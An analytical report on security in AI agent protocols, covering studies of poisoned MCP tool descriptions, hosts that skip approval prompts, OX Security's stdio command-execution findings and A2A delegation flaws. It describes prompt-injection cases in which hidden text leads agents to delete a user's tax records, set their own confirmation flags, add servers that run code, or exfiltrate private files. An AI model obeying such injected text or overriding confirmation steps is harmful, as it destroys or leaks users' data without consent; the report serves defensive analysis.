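| Continue 1.2.10 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code 2.0.25 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI 0.9.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Langflow 1.7 | Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cline 3.34.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
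| Cursor 1.6.45 | Several, on the default setting | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Huang and colleagues summarise this as attack success rates from 0% for Claude Desktop to 100% for Cursor. Each percentage comes from four verdicts, and Claude Desktop's 0% leaves out a partial result, in which it ignored the poisoned tool's claim to priority but could still call the tool if a user asked. Counted the same way, Continue, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Langflow also score 0%. The recommendation of Claude Desktop and Cline for security-sensitive work is hard to reconcile with the verdicts, because Cline ran the remote script and three clients that were not recommended had the same totals as Claude Desktop.

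The comparison also cannot separate the client's effect from the model's. Huang and colleagues write that they used one model everywhere except in Gemini CLI, but their own list of versions shows other models in Cursor, Cline and Langflow. They attribute many of the safe results to the model's refusal to follow the hidden instructions, with the exception of the file attack on Cline, where the client recognised the injection pattern and warned the user. Five of the seven clients passed tool descriptions to the model without checking them, and the other two checked them only partially. A vendor that relies on refusals may lose its protection when a user switches models.

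Huang and colleagues caution that their controlled setup may not reflect production, that more clients and configurations could be tested, and that the findings apply only to the versions assessed. They judged sandboxing from documentation without testing it. The results are a year old, so they are a poor guide to choosing a client today, but they are still good evidence that vendors who followed the same specification shipped very different protection.

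### What hosts do under default settings

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer comparison that covers more products but has a narrower scope. It examines how 41 popular open-source hosts (25 applications and 16 SDKs for building agents) handle an ordinary MCP tool call under default settings. An AI coding agent traced the call's path through each host's source code, and an agent from a different vendor independently traced 20 of the hosts and agreed every time. The team also ran seven hosts against a test server.

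Of the 41 hosts, 32 had no approval step, including all 16 SDKs and 16 of the 25 applications. Seven prompted before ordinary calls, among them VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed. Codex CLI used the tool's labels to decide whether to prompt, and Qwen Code used a language model to classify the call. In the other 39 hosts, a destructive label did not affect whether the host prompted.

This seems at odds with the maintainers' statement in March that the labels are most commonly used to drive confirmation prompts, though that may only be the most common of several rare uses. The read-only label has somewhat more effect because VS Code skips its prompt for tools marked read-only, but it is also the label a dishonest author would most want to set.

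Cline appears in both comparisons. It did fairly well against poisoned descriptions in November 2025, but the version that Yao and colleagues read had no approval step by default. The studies tested different versions and defences, so a customer who read only one of them could easily misjudge the product.

#### When each side relies on the other

Missing prompts would matter less if servers required confirmation themselves. Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official registry and estimated that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation on the server side (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). They count a tool as destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Most of the hosts in the study do not gate calls to these tools, yet one server for mapping software skips its own confirmation by default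 "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

Some servers request user approval through elicitation, but only certain hosts relay the request to the user. One database server requests approval before dropping a database, but proceeds if the host cannot relay the request. When connected to Cline or LibreChat on default settings, it drops the database without anyone's approval. The specification does not define whether a server should proceed or refuse when the host cannot relay its request.

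Yao and colleagues paired a sample of destructive tools with every host. In 60.7% of pairs with the 25 applications, no person had to approve the call. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, lowered the figure to 47.5%, though the team relied on documentation for those seven. Both figures are shares of possible combinations, so they give a little-used host the same weight as a popular one. They also do not account for users who have changed the defaults.

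The team also tested what an injected instruction can do when nobody has to approve the agent's actions. They built agents with four of the SDKs and five low-cost models, and asked each to delete one old note. The list of notes contained hidden text telling the model to delete the user's tax records too. One model never attempted this, while the other four deleted the records in 479 of 960 runs. On a server that only labeled its deletion tool as destructive, all 180 attempted deletions succeeded. Another version of the server required a confirmation flag, but the models could set the flag themselves and often did so even when the hidden text did not mention it.

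### Whether people read the prompts

An approval prompt protects users only if they read it. When prompts are frequent and nearly always harmless, people are likely to develop approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them. Huang and colleagues assume this habit in their threat model but do not measure it. Yao and colleagues count whether a blocking decision exists, "not whether users read it". Vendors therefore cannot use either study to estimate how much harm one more prompt would prevent.

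Huang and colleagues found that the approval prompts in Claude Desktop and Cline contained all of a call's inputs, but users had to scroll sideways to read long ones in full. An attacker can place stolen text beyond the visible edge. To prevent such leaks, the specification recommends that clients show tool inputs to the user before a call, but a prompt that leaves some of the text off-screen arguably complies.

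Unnecessary prompts could also become much more common. Yao and colleagues looked at tools that their software had flagged as possibly destructive but that turned out not to be. The 25 applications currently ask the user about 32.5% of the pairs involving these tools. If every host prompted unless a tool was labelled read-only or non-destructive, the figure would be 82.6%. A user who has approved eight harmless requests will probably give the ninth less attention. Better labelling would reduce this burden, but only for servers whose labels the host has reason to believe.

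### Client discretion or a required minimum

The first argument for leaving prompts to vendors is that their products vary. The maintainers say that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while enterprise customers want more labels than exist today. An SDK also has no screen of its own for showing a prompt, and 12 of the 16 SDKs in the November study gave developers either an approval option or a general hook where they could add one. Requiring approval would also be useless in a product whose users have stopped reading the prompts.

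Sandboxes are an alternative to approval prompts for some dangers. If a tool runs code in an isolated environment with no network access, an injected command can do limited damage and a prompt adds little. VS Code already skips its prompt for sandboxed servers. But a sandbox on the laptop does not stop the assistant from sending an email it has permission to send, or from deleting data in a remote database for which it holds a valid token, because the user opened those channels on purpose. For such calls, the vendor needs a person's approval or a rule about which calls are acceptable.

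The argument for a required minimum rests on how badly the present division works under default settings. Yao and colleagues calculated what several changes would do to the 60.7% of application pairs that run without approval:

| Change | Pairs without approval | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every host relays servers' questions to the user | 56.7% | Few extra prompts, but most destructive tools never ask |
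| Every host prompts unless a label marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | Many more prompts for harmless tools |
| Every destructive tool refuses if it cannot ask the user | 0% | Refusals in 71.0% of pairs |

The 5.4% figure is probably too low, because the sample leaves out destructive tools that the team's software did not flag. With those added, the share across all 41 hosts would be at least 10.6%. Even so, the host's default matters far more than anything a server author can do alone. Smith (2026) reported in November, in *MCP Servers Now Carry Their Own Playbooks*, that new Anthropic features let tool builders require human approval before risky actions. If such a requirement works through the host, it will protect users only when their host asks a person for approval.

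A required minimum could set the default and let an operator change it deliberately, without demanding a click before every call. A host would prompt for any tool that a trusted server had not marked as read-only. With no user present, it would follow the operator's policy or refuse. In the November tests, Codex CLI already refused when it ran without a user, because nobody could approve the call. An SDK could reject destructive calls until the developer connected an approval screen or explicitly turned the check off. According to *Exploring File Uploads and Downloads in MCP* (Delimarsky and St. Charles, 2026), the draft extension for file transfers already divides the decision this way for one action.

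Yao and colleagues suggest a smaller change to the protocol, a field in which a host declares that it obtains human approval. Servers could then limit refusals to calls where the host had not asked for approval. The declaration could be false, as could a "user approved" field on a single call, but it would be a specific public statement about the product that a customer could test in a lab and hold the vendor to. At the moment, a vendor whose product never asks for approval has usually not promised that it would.

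This evidence favors a required default over full vendor discretion, at least for tools that delete, send or pay. The most serious objection is approval fatigue, and a vendor would need to measure how people respond to prompts before anyone could say how much protection the extra prompts add. A required default based on the current labels would also not trigger a prompt in the mailbox example, because both tools are read-only.

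## The dispute over command execution in local MCP servers

When an MCP server runs on the same machine as the host, the host starts it by running a program. An attacker who can choose that program can do damage before the model calls any tool, so approval prompts for tool calls come too late to prevent it. In April 2026 the security company OX Security published evidence that many products let outsiders choose the program. Most of the companies whose replies it reported said the software was working as designed.

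### How a host starts a local server

Local servers usually use the stdio transport, which carries messages over standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. According to Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client launches the server as a subprocess, writes one message per line to its input and reads the replies from its output.

In the calendar task, the user's settings file might contain the command `python` and the argument `calendar_server.py`. The host passes both to the SDK, which asks the operating system to run them. The client finds out whether the program is an MCP server only after starting it and sending it a message. If it isn't one, the client reports an error, but the program has already run. The program has the host's privileges unless someone has restricted it, so it may be able to read the user's files and access keys.

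The specification has detailed rules for line breaks, cancelled requests and shutdown on this transport, but none about which commands a client may run or who may choose them. The official SDKs did not add any either. Cantina, a security firm, quotes the Python and TypeScript code, which takes the command as ordinary text and passes it on for execution. The TypeScript version bypasses the shell, so punctuation in the text cannot add a second command, but it does not restrict which command the text can specify.

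On a laptop, the user normally edits the settings file to choose which commands may run. On a website where customers build their own agents, it is harder to say who makes that decision, because a customer fills in the form but the website's operator owns the machine that runs the command.

### What OX Security found

In research that began in November 2025, OX examined GPT Researcher, an open-source research assistant that let users enter a command for their own MCP server. Any operating-system command entered there ran on the machine hosting the assistant. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that the researchers first suspected an adapter from LangChain, a framework for building agents, and then traced the behaviour to the official MCP SDK on which the adapter was built.

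OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports more than 30 disclosures to affected projects and at least ten CVEs, the public identifiers for known software flaws. Its table lists ten products, two of which share an identifier. At publication, OX marked three products as patched, one with a warning, and six only as reported. OX also ran commands on six live commercial platforms.

The products failed in different ways. LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI workflows, let visitors add a local server without logging in. Its developers intended it for local use, but OX Security found 915 copies on the public internet. OX reported the flaw on 11 January and got a direct acknowledgement on 18 March. Letta AI, a platform for agents with memory, offered only remote servers in its interface, but the underlying software still accepted local ones. Windsurf, a code editor, let its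 agent edit the file that lists MCP servers, so hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent add a server, which the editor ran without asking the user. Most other editors ask before they change that file, according to CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026).

### The estimate of 200,000 servers

OX's headline figure is "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances". Its researchers found 7,374 servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. They extrapolated the larger number from that count, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. The estimate assumes about 27 vulnerable instances for each one found, and OX's advisory does not justify that ratio. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, a summary for security managers, replaces the upper limit with a minimum of "200K+ exposed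 servers".

The word "servers" is also misleading. *Exposed by Design* points out that remote networks cannot reach a local stdio server. Shodan therefore presumably found web applications, such as LangFlow, that can start one. The public MCP servers that Censys counted are remote, so that count neither supports nor contradicts the estimate.

OX sells software security products, and its platform now flags the coding pattern the advisory warns about, so it has a commercial reason to prefer a high estimate. Its findings on named products do not depend on the estimate and are much better evidence.

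### Whose job each company said it was

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. The table gives the replies that OX reported, as quoted on the blog flyingpenguin, whose author also promotes a security gateway.

| Company or project | Reply | Who has to prevent misuse, on that reply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Running commands is an explicit part of stdio, and the design is a secure default | Not stated |
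| LangChain | Application authors must validate input from untrusted sources | Application author |
| FastMCP, a library for building MCP software | Starting a subprocess is by design and follows the specification | Not stated |
| Google, for Gemini CLI | Known issue, with no fix planned soon | Nobody |
| Cursor, a code editor | By design, because users must accept changes to the settings file | User |

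OX also said that Anthropic considered sanitizing commands to be the developer's responsibility. Anthropic had issued no statement of its own as of 1 May, and VentureBeat attributed this account of its position to OX, treating only the word "expected" as on the record. ITPro describes another reply to OX, in which Anthropic rejected a report because the user has to approve the file change first. That reasoning suits a code editor, where the user can see the proposed change, but not LangFlow, where the attacker was filling in the form.

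Two of the replies can be checked against other documents. FastMCP is right that the specification tells clients to launch a subprocess. Cursor's reply is consistent with its own security advisory on an earlier flaw, which Cantina describes. Injected text could make Cursor's agent add a server entry and so run code. Cursor fixed this by stopping the agent from writing to the files that hold these entries without approval. It thus accepted a duty to ask for approval but left the decision to the user. VentureBeat objects that a user who approves a settings change has not given informed consent if the screen hides that the change will run a program.

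OX demanded a root fix from Anthropic, which had already handed the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, so even who should make the fix was less clear than the advisory implied.

### The trust boundary in MCP's security policy

The Model Context Protocol project states its position in its security policy and summarises the policy on its website. Flaws in the specification, injection bugs in official SDKs, sandbox escapes and leaked tokens all count as vulnerabilities. When a client and server communicate over stdio, though, the SDK doesn't protect either from the other. A malicious server can already run code because someone started it, and a malicious client already controls the process it launched. The maintainers treat a flaw that only lets one crash or stall the other as an ordinary bug. Anyone who runs local servers with reduced privileges has to enforce that isolation themselves.

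This reasoning is sound for two programs on one machine. But in OX's cases, the command comes from an outsider who is neither the client nor the server, and the summary does not discuss that situation. It implies that the flaw lies in an application that accepts a command from an outsider, not in an SDK that runs the command it was given. Cantina quotes the maintainers' meeting notes of 31 March 2026, which are blunter: "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution."

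The project had already put one duty on client vendors. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed that a client offering one-click installation MUST show the complete command, warn the user and wait for approval. The proposal is now final, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* repeats the rule and also recommends that clients run local servers in a sandbox. Delimarsky acknowledged that users may approve malicious commands anyway.

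The rule protects someone who clicks a link that would install a server on their own laptop. It would not protect LangFlow's operators, because the attacker would see the prompt and approve it.

### Four proposed changes

OX asked for several changes, which fall into four groups. Anthropic declined to alter the protocol's architecture.

| Change | Who would have to act | What it would break | What would stay exposed |
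|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of commands | SDK maintainers, then application developers | Products where users can add any server | Listed programs that can run other code |
| "Dangerous mode" flag | SDK maintainers, then developers who need the exception | Existing applications, until their developers add the flag | Applications whose developers set the flag and check nothing |
| Sandbox | SDK maintainers, client vendors or operators | Servers that need the user's files, programs or network | Anything the sandbox lets the server reach |
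| Marketplace checks | Marketplace operators | Little existing software, though publishing would be slower | Commands that never came from a marketplace |

#### Lists of commands

OX Security described the list in more than one way. According to CSO Online, OX proposed that the SDKs block high-risk programs, such as command shells and file-deletion tools, by default. In its technical account, OX suggests that developers set the permitted commands in advance and let users choose among them.

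Flowise, a tool for building AI agents, already had a list of permitted programs and removed special characters from the input. The list included npx, which downloads and runs JavaScript packages but can also run other commands, and OX used it to bypass the filter in a single step. The same weakness made it possible to bypass the list in Upsonic, an agent framework.

OX Security concludes that improvised filters are insufficient when the architecture allows any subprocess. The result also counts against part of OX's own proposal. A central list of allowed program names that included npx would create the same vulnerability in every product that relied on it. A list without npx would block many legitimate servers. *Exposed by Design* names npm packages, which users launch with npx, as one of the main ways people distribute local servers. With a central list, though, the SDK maintainers could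 correct a mistake once for everyone.

llmist, a small library, has built such a default. According to *MCP Security*, it refuses to start a local server unless the server's program is on a list of eight allowed programs or the developer has marked the entry as trusted. It also rejects commands that contain spaces or shell characters. This shows that the change is technically feasible, but the list includes npx, Node and Python, which run whatever code they receive.

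A list of complete server entries is safer than a list of program names. Cantina recommends a catalogue in which the user picks an approved server and the platform fills in the command. Customers of a hosted platform could no longer add their own server by supplying a command, though they could still connect to it remotely. The restriction is a bigger problem on a laptop, because many people use local servers to run software they wrote themselves.

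#### A "dangerous mode" flag

OX Security also suggested a flag that developers would set to declare that their application allows arbitrary commands. In one version, the SDK would require the flag whenever an application used "dynamic arguments", meaning values not fixed in its code. But the SDK receives only text, so it cannot detect whether the developer wrote it or a stranger typed it into a form.

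If the SDK required the flag for every launch, developers of harmless applications would set it too, and it would soon stop distinguishing risky applications from harmless ones. The flag is useful only with a list of allowed entries, so the SDK could run the entries a developer has registered in the code and refuse everything else unless the flag is set. llmist's trust setting works roughly like this, except that its list contains programs rather than complete entries.

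#### Sandboxes and marketplace checks

A sandbox limits the damage whichever command runs, so nobody has to predict which inputs are dangerous. For this reason, VentureBeat advises companies to isolate the process rather than rely on lists. CSO Online reports that some maintainers told OX they would not change their software because it already runs commands inside containers. But a sandbox must still give a calendar server access to the user's calendar and a coding server access to the user's code. An SDK maintainer cannot know what each server needs, so the client vendor or operator would have to set the permissions.

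Marketplace checks address malicious packages, which are a real danger, since nine of the 11 marketplaces OX tested accepted its harmless trial server. These checks would not have protected LangFlow or Letta AI, where the attacker supplied the command directly.

SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* called GitHub's installation an exception in OX Security's tests and proof that security gating on installation is possible. OX Security reported that GitHub's managed registry blocked the trial server and that its coding assistant, Copilot, showed an explicit warning. Neither measure restricts which commands the SDK will run, and CSO Online lists Copilot among the products that contain the same launching code. GitHub's example is good evidence that a large company can put checks around the launcher, but it does not show that a command filter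 works.

### Whether the SDK should refuse by default

The best argument for the present design is that the stdio transport exists to launch programs. In VentureBeat's account of this argument, anyone who can edit the configuration already has authority to run commands on that machine, and a restriction would either break the transport or move the danger into the program it launches. Stdio also limits access to the client that started the server, which is why Model Context Protocol recommends it for local servers. Other programs may be able to reach a server that listens on a network port.

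Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* summarises a related argument from ARMO, another security company, that stdio is no more dangerous than `npm install`, the command developers use to add JavaScript packages. The comparison holds for a developer who picks a package and accepts the risk on their own laptop. It fails for several of OX's most serious cases because, on a hosted platform, one person picks the command and another bears the risk. Smimite, writing for the maker of an MCP server, accordingly reads the finding more narrowly than its headline, as a problem with clients that accept launch settings from untrusted sources.

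The opposing argument is that developers inherit this behavior from the libraries they use. LangChain's adapter and FastMCP pass the launch settings through unchanged, so GPT Researcher's developers were two layers away from the code that ran the command, and nothing in either layer warned them. Carter Rees, an AI executive, argued in a VentureBeat interview that the problem stops being a developer's mistake once the same failure recurs across so many independent products. flyingpenguin counts more than 32,000 dependent code repositories. That figure overstates the exposure, since an outsider can't change the launch settings of an application that always starts the same server, but it indicates how far a new default could spread.

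OX's cases suggest that an SDK that by default refused any command the developer had not registered would protect some products more than others. Letta AI did not offer local servers in its interface, so the refusal would probably have blocked the attack without affecting its users. LangFlow did offer them, so its developers would have had to switch the check off deliberately, and might then have noticed that visitors could use the feature without logging in. Windsurf's users add their own servers, so the editor would need a standing exception, and only Windsurf could make sure that a person approved each new entry. Flowise might well have registered npx and stayed exposed.

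Such a default mainly helps developers who never considered whether to restrict commands. They seem to be the majority, since CSO Online reports that few developers had tried to filter commands. The SDK maintainers should therefore be responsible for the default refusal, and application vendors for each exception they make. Customers could check open-source products for exceptions by searching the code. However, some applications would stop working when their developers upgraded the SDK, and those that stayed on an old version would not benefit.

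### Changes since the disclosure

Most of the visible changes are in documentation. Nine days after OX first made contact in January, Anthropic updated its security policy to advise developers to use stdio adapters with caution. In early April, the policy in the Python SDK's repository, Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, still contained only instructions for reporting flaws. By July, the project's website had the fuller account of the stdio trust boundary. That account makes it clearer to operators that isolation is their job, but it does not make any existing product safer.

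On 1 May VentureBeat found no command list or other architectural fix in the official SDKs. The July revision of the specification did not add a limit on commands either. The November 2025 Model Context Protocol text recommended that clients support stdio whenever possible. That recommendation no longer appears beside the list of transports on the current page, but stdio is still one of the two standard transports.

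The new text also notes that the same message format works over other local channels, such as Unix domain sockets, which connect programs that are already running. An operator could start approved servers and let the application connect to them, so the application would never handle a command. This would suit a hosted platform better than a laptop, where someone would still have to start each server.

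The July release was a good opportunity for a stricter default, because it broke existing software anyway. All four of the project's top-tier SDKs supported the new version by the end of the first day, according to Kale, so the maintainers can evidently update the main SDKs quickly. The project's security group now lists stdio process isolation as a topic for its transports working group, according to Model Context Protocol. The policy still includes a warning that the SDK's stdio transport "is not a sandbox".

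## Delegation between agents and protocols used together

When the laptop assistant uses MCP servers, its host can monitor every call. But when the assistant hands work to another company's agent, which may hand part of it to a third, no vendor sees the whole task. A2A, the main protocol for such handovers, has no rule on how much authority one agent may pass to another.

### How A2A hands over a task

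Suppose the assistant asks a scheduling agent at another company to find the free hour on Thursday. The assistant first fetches that agent's card, usually from a fixed path on the company's website. The card lists the agent's skills and the login methods it accepts. Each skill is little more than a name, a description and some keywords, all written by the agent's publisher. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the publisher MAY sign the card, and callers SHOULD verify a signature before trusting the card.

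The assistant then logs in and sends a message in ordinary language. The scheduling agent either answers at once or opens a task. The message has no field for the skill or operation the assistant wants. AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents, points out that the scheduling agent has to infer it from the text. An operator can block `delete_event` by name in MCP because each call names its tool, but an A2A message has no equivalent name to block.

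| Property | What A2A requires or recommends | Who has to supply the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a task | The receiving agent MUST check every request | Its operator, who decides where the boundaries lie |
| Scope of authority | No limit on what an agent may pass on | The agent's implementation, the issuer of the credential or an extension |
| Consent | An agent can pause and ask, but no rule defines when it must | The agent's author |
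| Audit | Agents SHOULD log security events and provide trails for sensitive operations | Each agent's operator, separately |
| Revocation | Agents SHOULD have a way to revoke credentials, with no defined effect on a running task | The agent's implementation, the issuer of the credential or an extension |

A2A is therefore strict about who may look at a task and loose about what the task may do.

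When an agent pauses its task to ask for authorization, its caller can pause its own task too and pass the request up until it reaches a person. According to AGNTCY, the current draft adds that an agent MUST NOT treat the pause itself as permission and may not assume by default that a credential covers later messages in the same task. These limits stop an agent from assuming permission it wasn't given, but they don't restrict what an approval can cover.

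### The missing subset rule

A2A lacks a rule that an agent may delegate to another agent only capabilities it holds itself. Zheng and Zhang call this rule delegation monotonicity and write it as `delegation[A][B] ⊆ original_caps[A]` for every pair of different agents A and B.

In an example with three agents, agent A is the user's assistant, which may read the calendar, change it and send email. Agent B handles scheduling and needs only to read the calendar. B asks agent C, which books meeting rooms, to reserve a room and resolve any scheduling conflict.

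| Handover | Permissions passed on | What the sender holds for this task | Subset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | `calendar.read` | `calendar.read`, `calendar.write`, `email.send` | Yes |
| B to C | `calendar.read`, `calendar.write` | `calendar.read` | No |

B cannot pass on write access it never had, but the second handover can still succeed if C already has that access, for instance because the user's employer connected C to the calendar for another purpose. C recognises B as a legitimate customer, treats its message as an instruction and deletes an appointment. Every login is valid, but C cannot detect that A gave B read access only, because each agent can identify only its immediate caller.

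The formula has a loophole because it compares a grant with the sender's original capabilities. If B had write access to the same calendar under some other arrangement, the second handover would pass. For a chain of tasks, the formula has to compare the grant with what B received for this task.

IETF's *OAuth2.0 Ext. for Multi-Agent Collab*, a June 2026 Internet-Draft, has a related rule under which an authorization server issues each sub-agent in a task group a token with permissions no broader than the group's. This caps the total permissions and takes the decision away from B. The rule alone would not rule out the example, because a group with write access could include both a B that only reads and a C that writes.

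### A2ABreak and its eleven flaws

*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, September 2026) examined what an attacker can do in A2A without breaking any of its rules. It assumed that every party follows each MUST and SHOULD and turns on every optional safeguard, such as card signing. Any flaw that remains under this assumption is in the specification itself, so even vendors that comply fully will have it.

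The team used Claude models to split version 1.0.0 of the specification into 929 statements and checked each against the source. Only 283 described a change of state. From these they built a finite-state machine with 37 states and 76 transitions, which maps the states an exchange can be in and the events that move it between them. A model searched this map for attacks that no rule blocks, and a second pass tried to refute each attack by finding a rule that blocks it.

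Five searches produced 17 candidates, of which the automated check rejected one. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate and overturned four because existing rules already prevented the attack. Excluding the duplicate, they confirmed 11 of 15, which gives the reported precision of 73.3%. The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with the share of real flaws found. That score is correct only if the tool missed nothing, which can't be checked because nobody has a complete list of A2A's flaws. When the researchers gave a model the specification without the map, it proposed nine attacks, but none survived the same check.

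#### Who asked for the credential

Multi-hop identity loss, as Lotfi and colleagues call it, is the finding closest to the three-agent example. Suppose B is malicious and C, this time, has no write access. C pauses its task and asks for authorization to change the calendar. B passes the request to A, and A shows it to the user. The request appears to come from the user's own assistant, and no field identifies C, B or the length of the chain. If the user approves and the credential is sent back through A and B, B can keep a copy and reuse it.

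The specification addresses part of this by recommending that credentials go directly to the agent that needs them, over a separate secure channel. If they do pass through the chain, it recommends binding them to the agent that made the request, so that others cannot use them. Lotfi and colleagues object that nobody can bind a credential to an agent the protocol never identifies. This is a good objection when several companies are involved, but the recommendation can work as written if A's operator already knows C and has its public key.

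A related flaw lets an authorization grow in scope as agents pass it on. Other flaws affect availability, because agents can delegate in a circle, each waiting for the next, and no rule requires a paused task to time out.

#### Entering another customer's conversation

An A2A agent can group tasks under a context identifier so that it remembers earlier ones. A caller may start a new task in an existing context by supplying its identifier. Lotfi and colleagues found no rule that ties a context to its creator, so a customer who learns the identifier of another customer's context could join that conversation, receive answers based on its contents and add misleading material to it.

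This finding is more open to dispute. A2A requires servers to limit access to "tasks and other resources" according to the caller's authorization. Lotfi and colleagues read the requirement as covering only tasks, but a server author who counted a context as a resource would have to refuse the second customer. Some implementers evidently did not read it that way. amit-raut's pull request, *SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection*, reports the same behaviour in version 0.3.25 of an A2A SDK and rates its severity at 8.6 out of 10. One explicit sentence in the specification would settle which reading is intended.

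The team also objects to agents advertising skills that nobody has verified. A signature on a card proves only who published it, so an agent that advertises expertise in tax law may have none and still receive the client's tax records.

#### What the maintainers have done

Lotfi and colleagues told the A2A project about the two flaws they considered most severe, context injection and identity loss. The project's Technical Steering Committee is working with them on changes to the specification. Lotfi and colleagues do not say whether the committee accepts that these are defects.

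Earlier activity suggests that additions will be optional. In May 2026 the project opened a repository for a2aproject's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026), which it labels experimental and subject to breaking changes. The pull request on context identifiers was still open that month. The paper's proposed fixes go further. They would make ownership of contexts a MUST and require each authorization request to carry a signed record of its origin. The researchers tested these two fixes, and a third for verified skills, in small formal models. In each model, the attack was possible under the present rules but not with the fix.

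Before A2ABreak, *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) had already described six concrete attacks on systems that use protocols such as A2A. A2ABreak's contribution is to separate flaws in the protocol's text from flaws in products.

### A web page, a file and no rule between them

Combining protocols creates a different problem, which can arise even when every agent is honest. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) presents a method called AgentThread and takes its main example from a demonstration by the security company Snyk. A user asks an agent to summarise a web page. One MCP server fetches pages, and another converts files, including local ones, into plain text. The model follows an instruction hidden in the page, reads a private file through the second server and sends the contents to the attacker through the first.

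Neither the server that fetches web pages nor the server that reads files malfunctions. The first server's developer can restrict which addresses it contacts, and the second's can restrict which folders it opens, but neither developer sees the calls to the other's server. The host chooses the tools and may ask for consent. No specification makes anyone responsible for ensuring that text from a web page doesn't cause the agent to read a private file and send it out.

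Zheng and colleagues conclude that the owner is "between components". This accurately describes what the documents assign but understates what the host could do. The host sees both calls and could stop the second, as with the mailbox and web tools earlier. The conclusion is much stronger if the file reader sits behind an A2A agent at another company, because the host then cannot see the file being read, the other company sees only a request from a customer, and nobody sees both steps.

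### From specification text to failed tests

Zheng and colleagues applied AgentThread to MCP, A2A, the Agent Network Protocol, the Agent Client Protocol and the Agent Communication Protocol, which had merged into A2A. They collected the specifications, schemas and SDK documentation, then used software to help turn each relevant rule into a record of its wording, strength (MUST, SHOULD, MAY or absent), source and the party it binds. A validator rejected any record whose source passage did not exist.

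A compiler translated the accepted records into TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and permitted steps. The team wrote the desired safety properties in the same language. The program TLC then tried sequences of up to 12 operations and reported the shortest one that broke each property. For A2A, it found a sequence in which one agent delegates a capability and an attacker passes it on beyond the recipient's original grant. One of the MCP results required no attacker, only a session that closed while the credential it had used stayed valid.

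Finally, the team tried to reproduce these sequences in real software. Hand-written adapters turned each step into an SDK call, and the team checked whether the property that had failed in the model also failed there.

Of the 55 combinations of eleven checks and five protocols, 35 failed at the specification level, 10 passed and 10 did not apply.

| Protocol | Checks failed | Passed | Not applicable or not checked | SDK tests |
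|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 10 | 0 | 1 | 18 |
| Agent Communication Protocol | 8 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| A2A | 6 | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Agent Network Protocol | 5 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

The remaining 16 of the 80 implementation tests covered three MCP reference servers and combinations of protocols.

Some failed checks break a protocol's own rules, such as MCP's unsanitized tool output, which violates a MUST requirement. A2A's failures on delegation, consent, audit and credentials are what Zheng and colleagues call hardening gaps, where their framework requires something that the protocol does not. The most severe result for a single protocol was also a hardening gap. The Agent Client Protocol lets a coding agent write files to any path and makes asking permission optional, so hostile text in a code repository could lead the agent to alter security settings elsewhere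 on the machine.

In some of the 80 tests, the team ran the SDK and observed the failure, while in others it confirmed only that the code contains no function or field that could prevent it. Five injected texts passed through the MCP SDK unchanged, and so did all 11 injection patterns the team tried on the reference servers. This proves that the text reaches the model, but not that a model would follow it.

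The paper is inconsistent about how many findings the tests confirmed. Its main matrix marks 12 of the 35 findings as failures in both specification and software, all in MCP, A2A or the Agent Communication Protocol. A separate table of test results adds eight more for the other two protocols. The results for MCP and A2A are the same in both tables.

### What breaks at the bridge

To study protocols used together, Zheng and colleagues connected two protocol models through a third component, the bridge, and listed what it may read, write or pass on. They then stated obligations, which are properties that should still hold once the protocols are connected. For example, text from one protocol should not widen an agent's authority in the other, and an auditor should be able to follow an action from one protocol to the other. The model checker TLC found counterexamples to 30 of the 43 obligations.

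| Combination | Obligations | Broken | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 | Tool output leads the bridge to widen an agent's authority |
| One MCP server calling another | 7 | 5 | Injected text arrives through a server the host trusts |
| MCP and Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 4 | Injected text leads to a change on the user's machine |
| A2A and Agent Communication Protocol | 5 | 3 | The two models of authority conflict |
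| MCP and Agent Communication Protocol | 4 | 3 | A request avoids a consent step |
| Agent Network Protocol and MCP | 4 | 3 | A verified sender supplies unsafe content |
| Agent Network Protocol and A2A | 4 | 3 | A verified agent delegates too much |
| Two A2A systems joined together | 4 | 2 | Authority grows as it crosses between them |

In the first row, an MCP tool returns hostile text to a coordinating agent that assigns work over A2A. The text leads the coordinator to give another agent more authority than its original grant allowed. MCP's logs, if they exist, end at the tool result, and A2A's begin with the new task, so neither includes the step that connects them.

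Consent can disappear in a similar way. The earlier study, Zheng and Zhang's AgentRFC, describes an operation that needs the user's approval under one protocol but reaches the same resource through another that has no approval step. The party that built the bridge between the protocols may have chosen this route without ever deciding to remove the approval.

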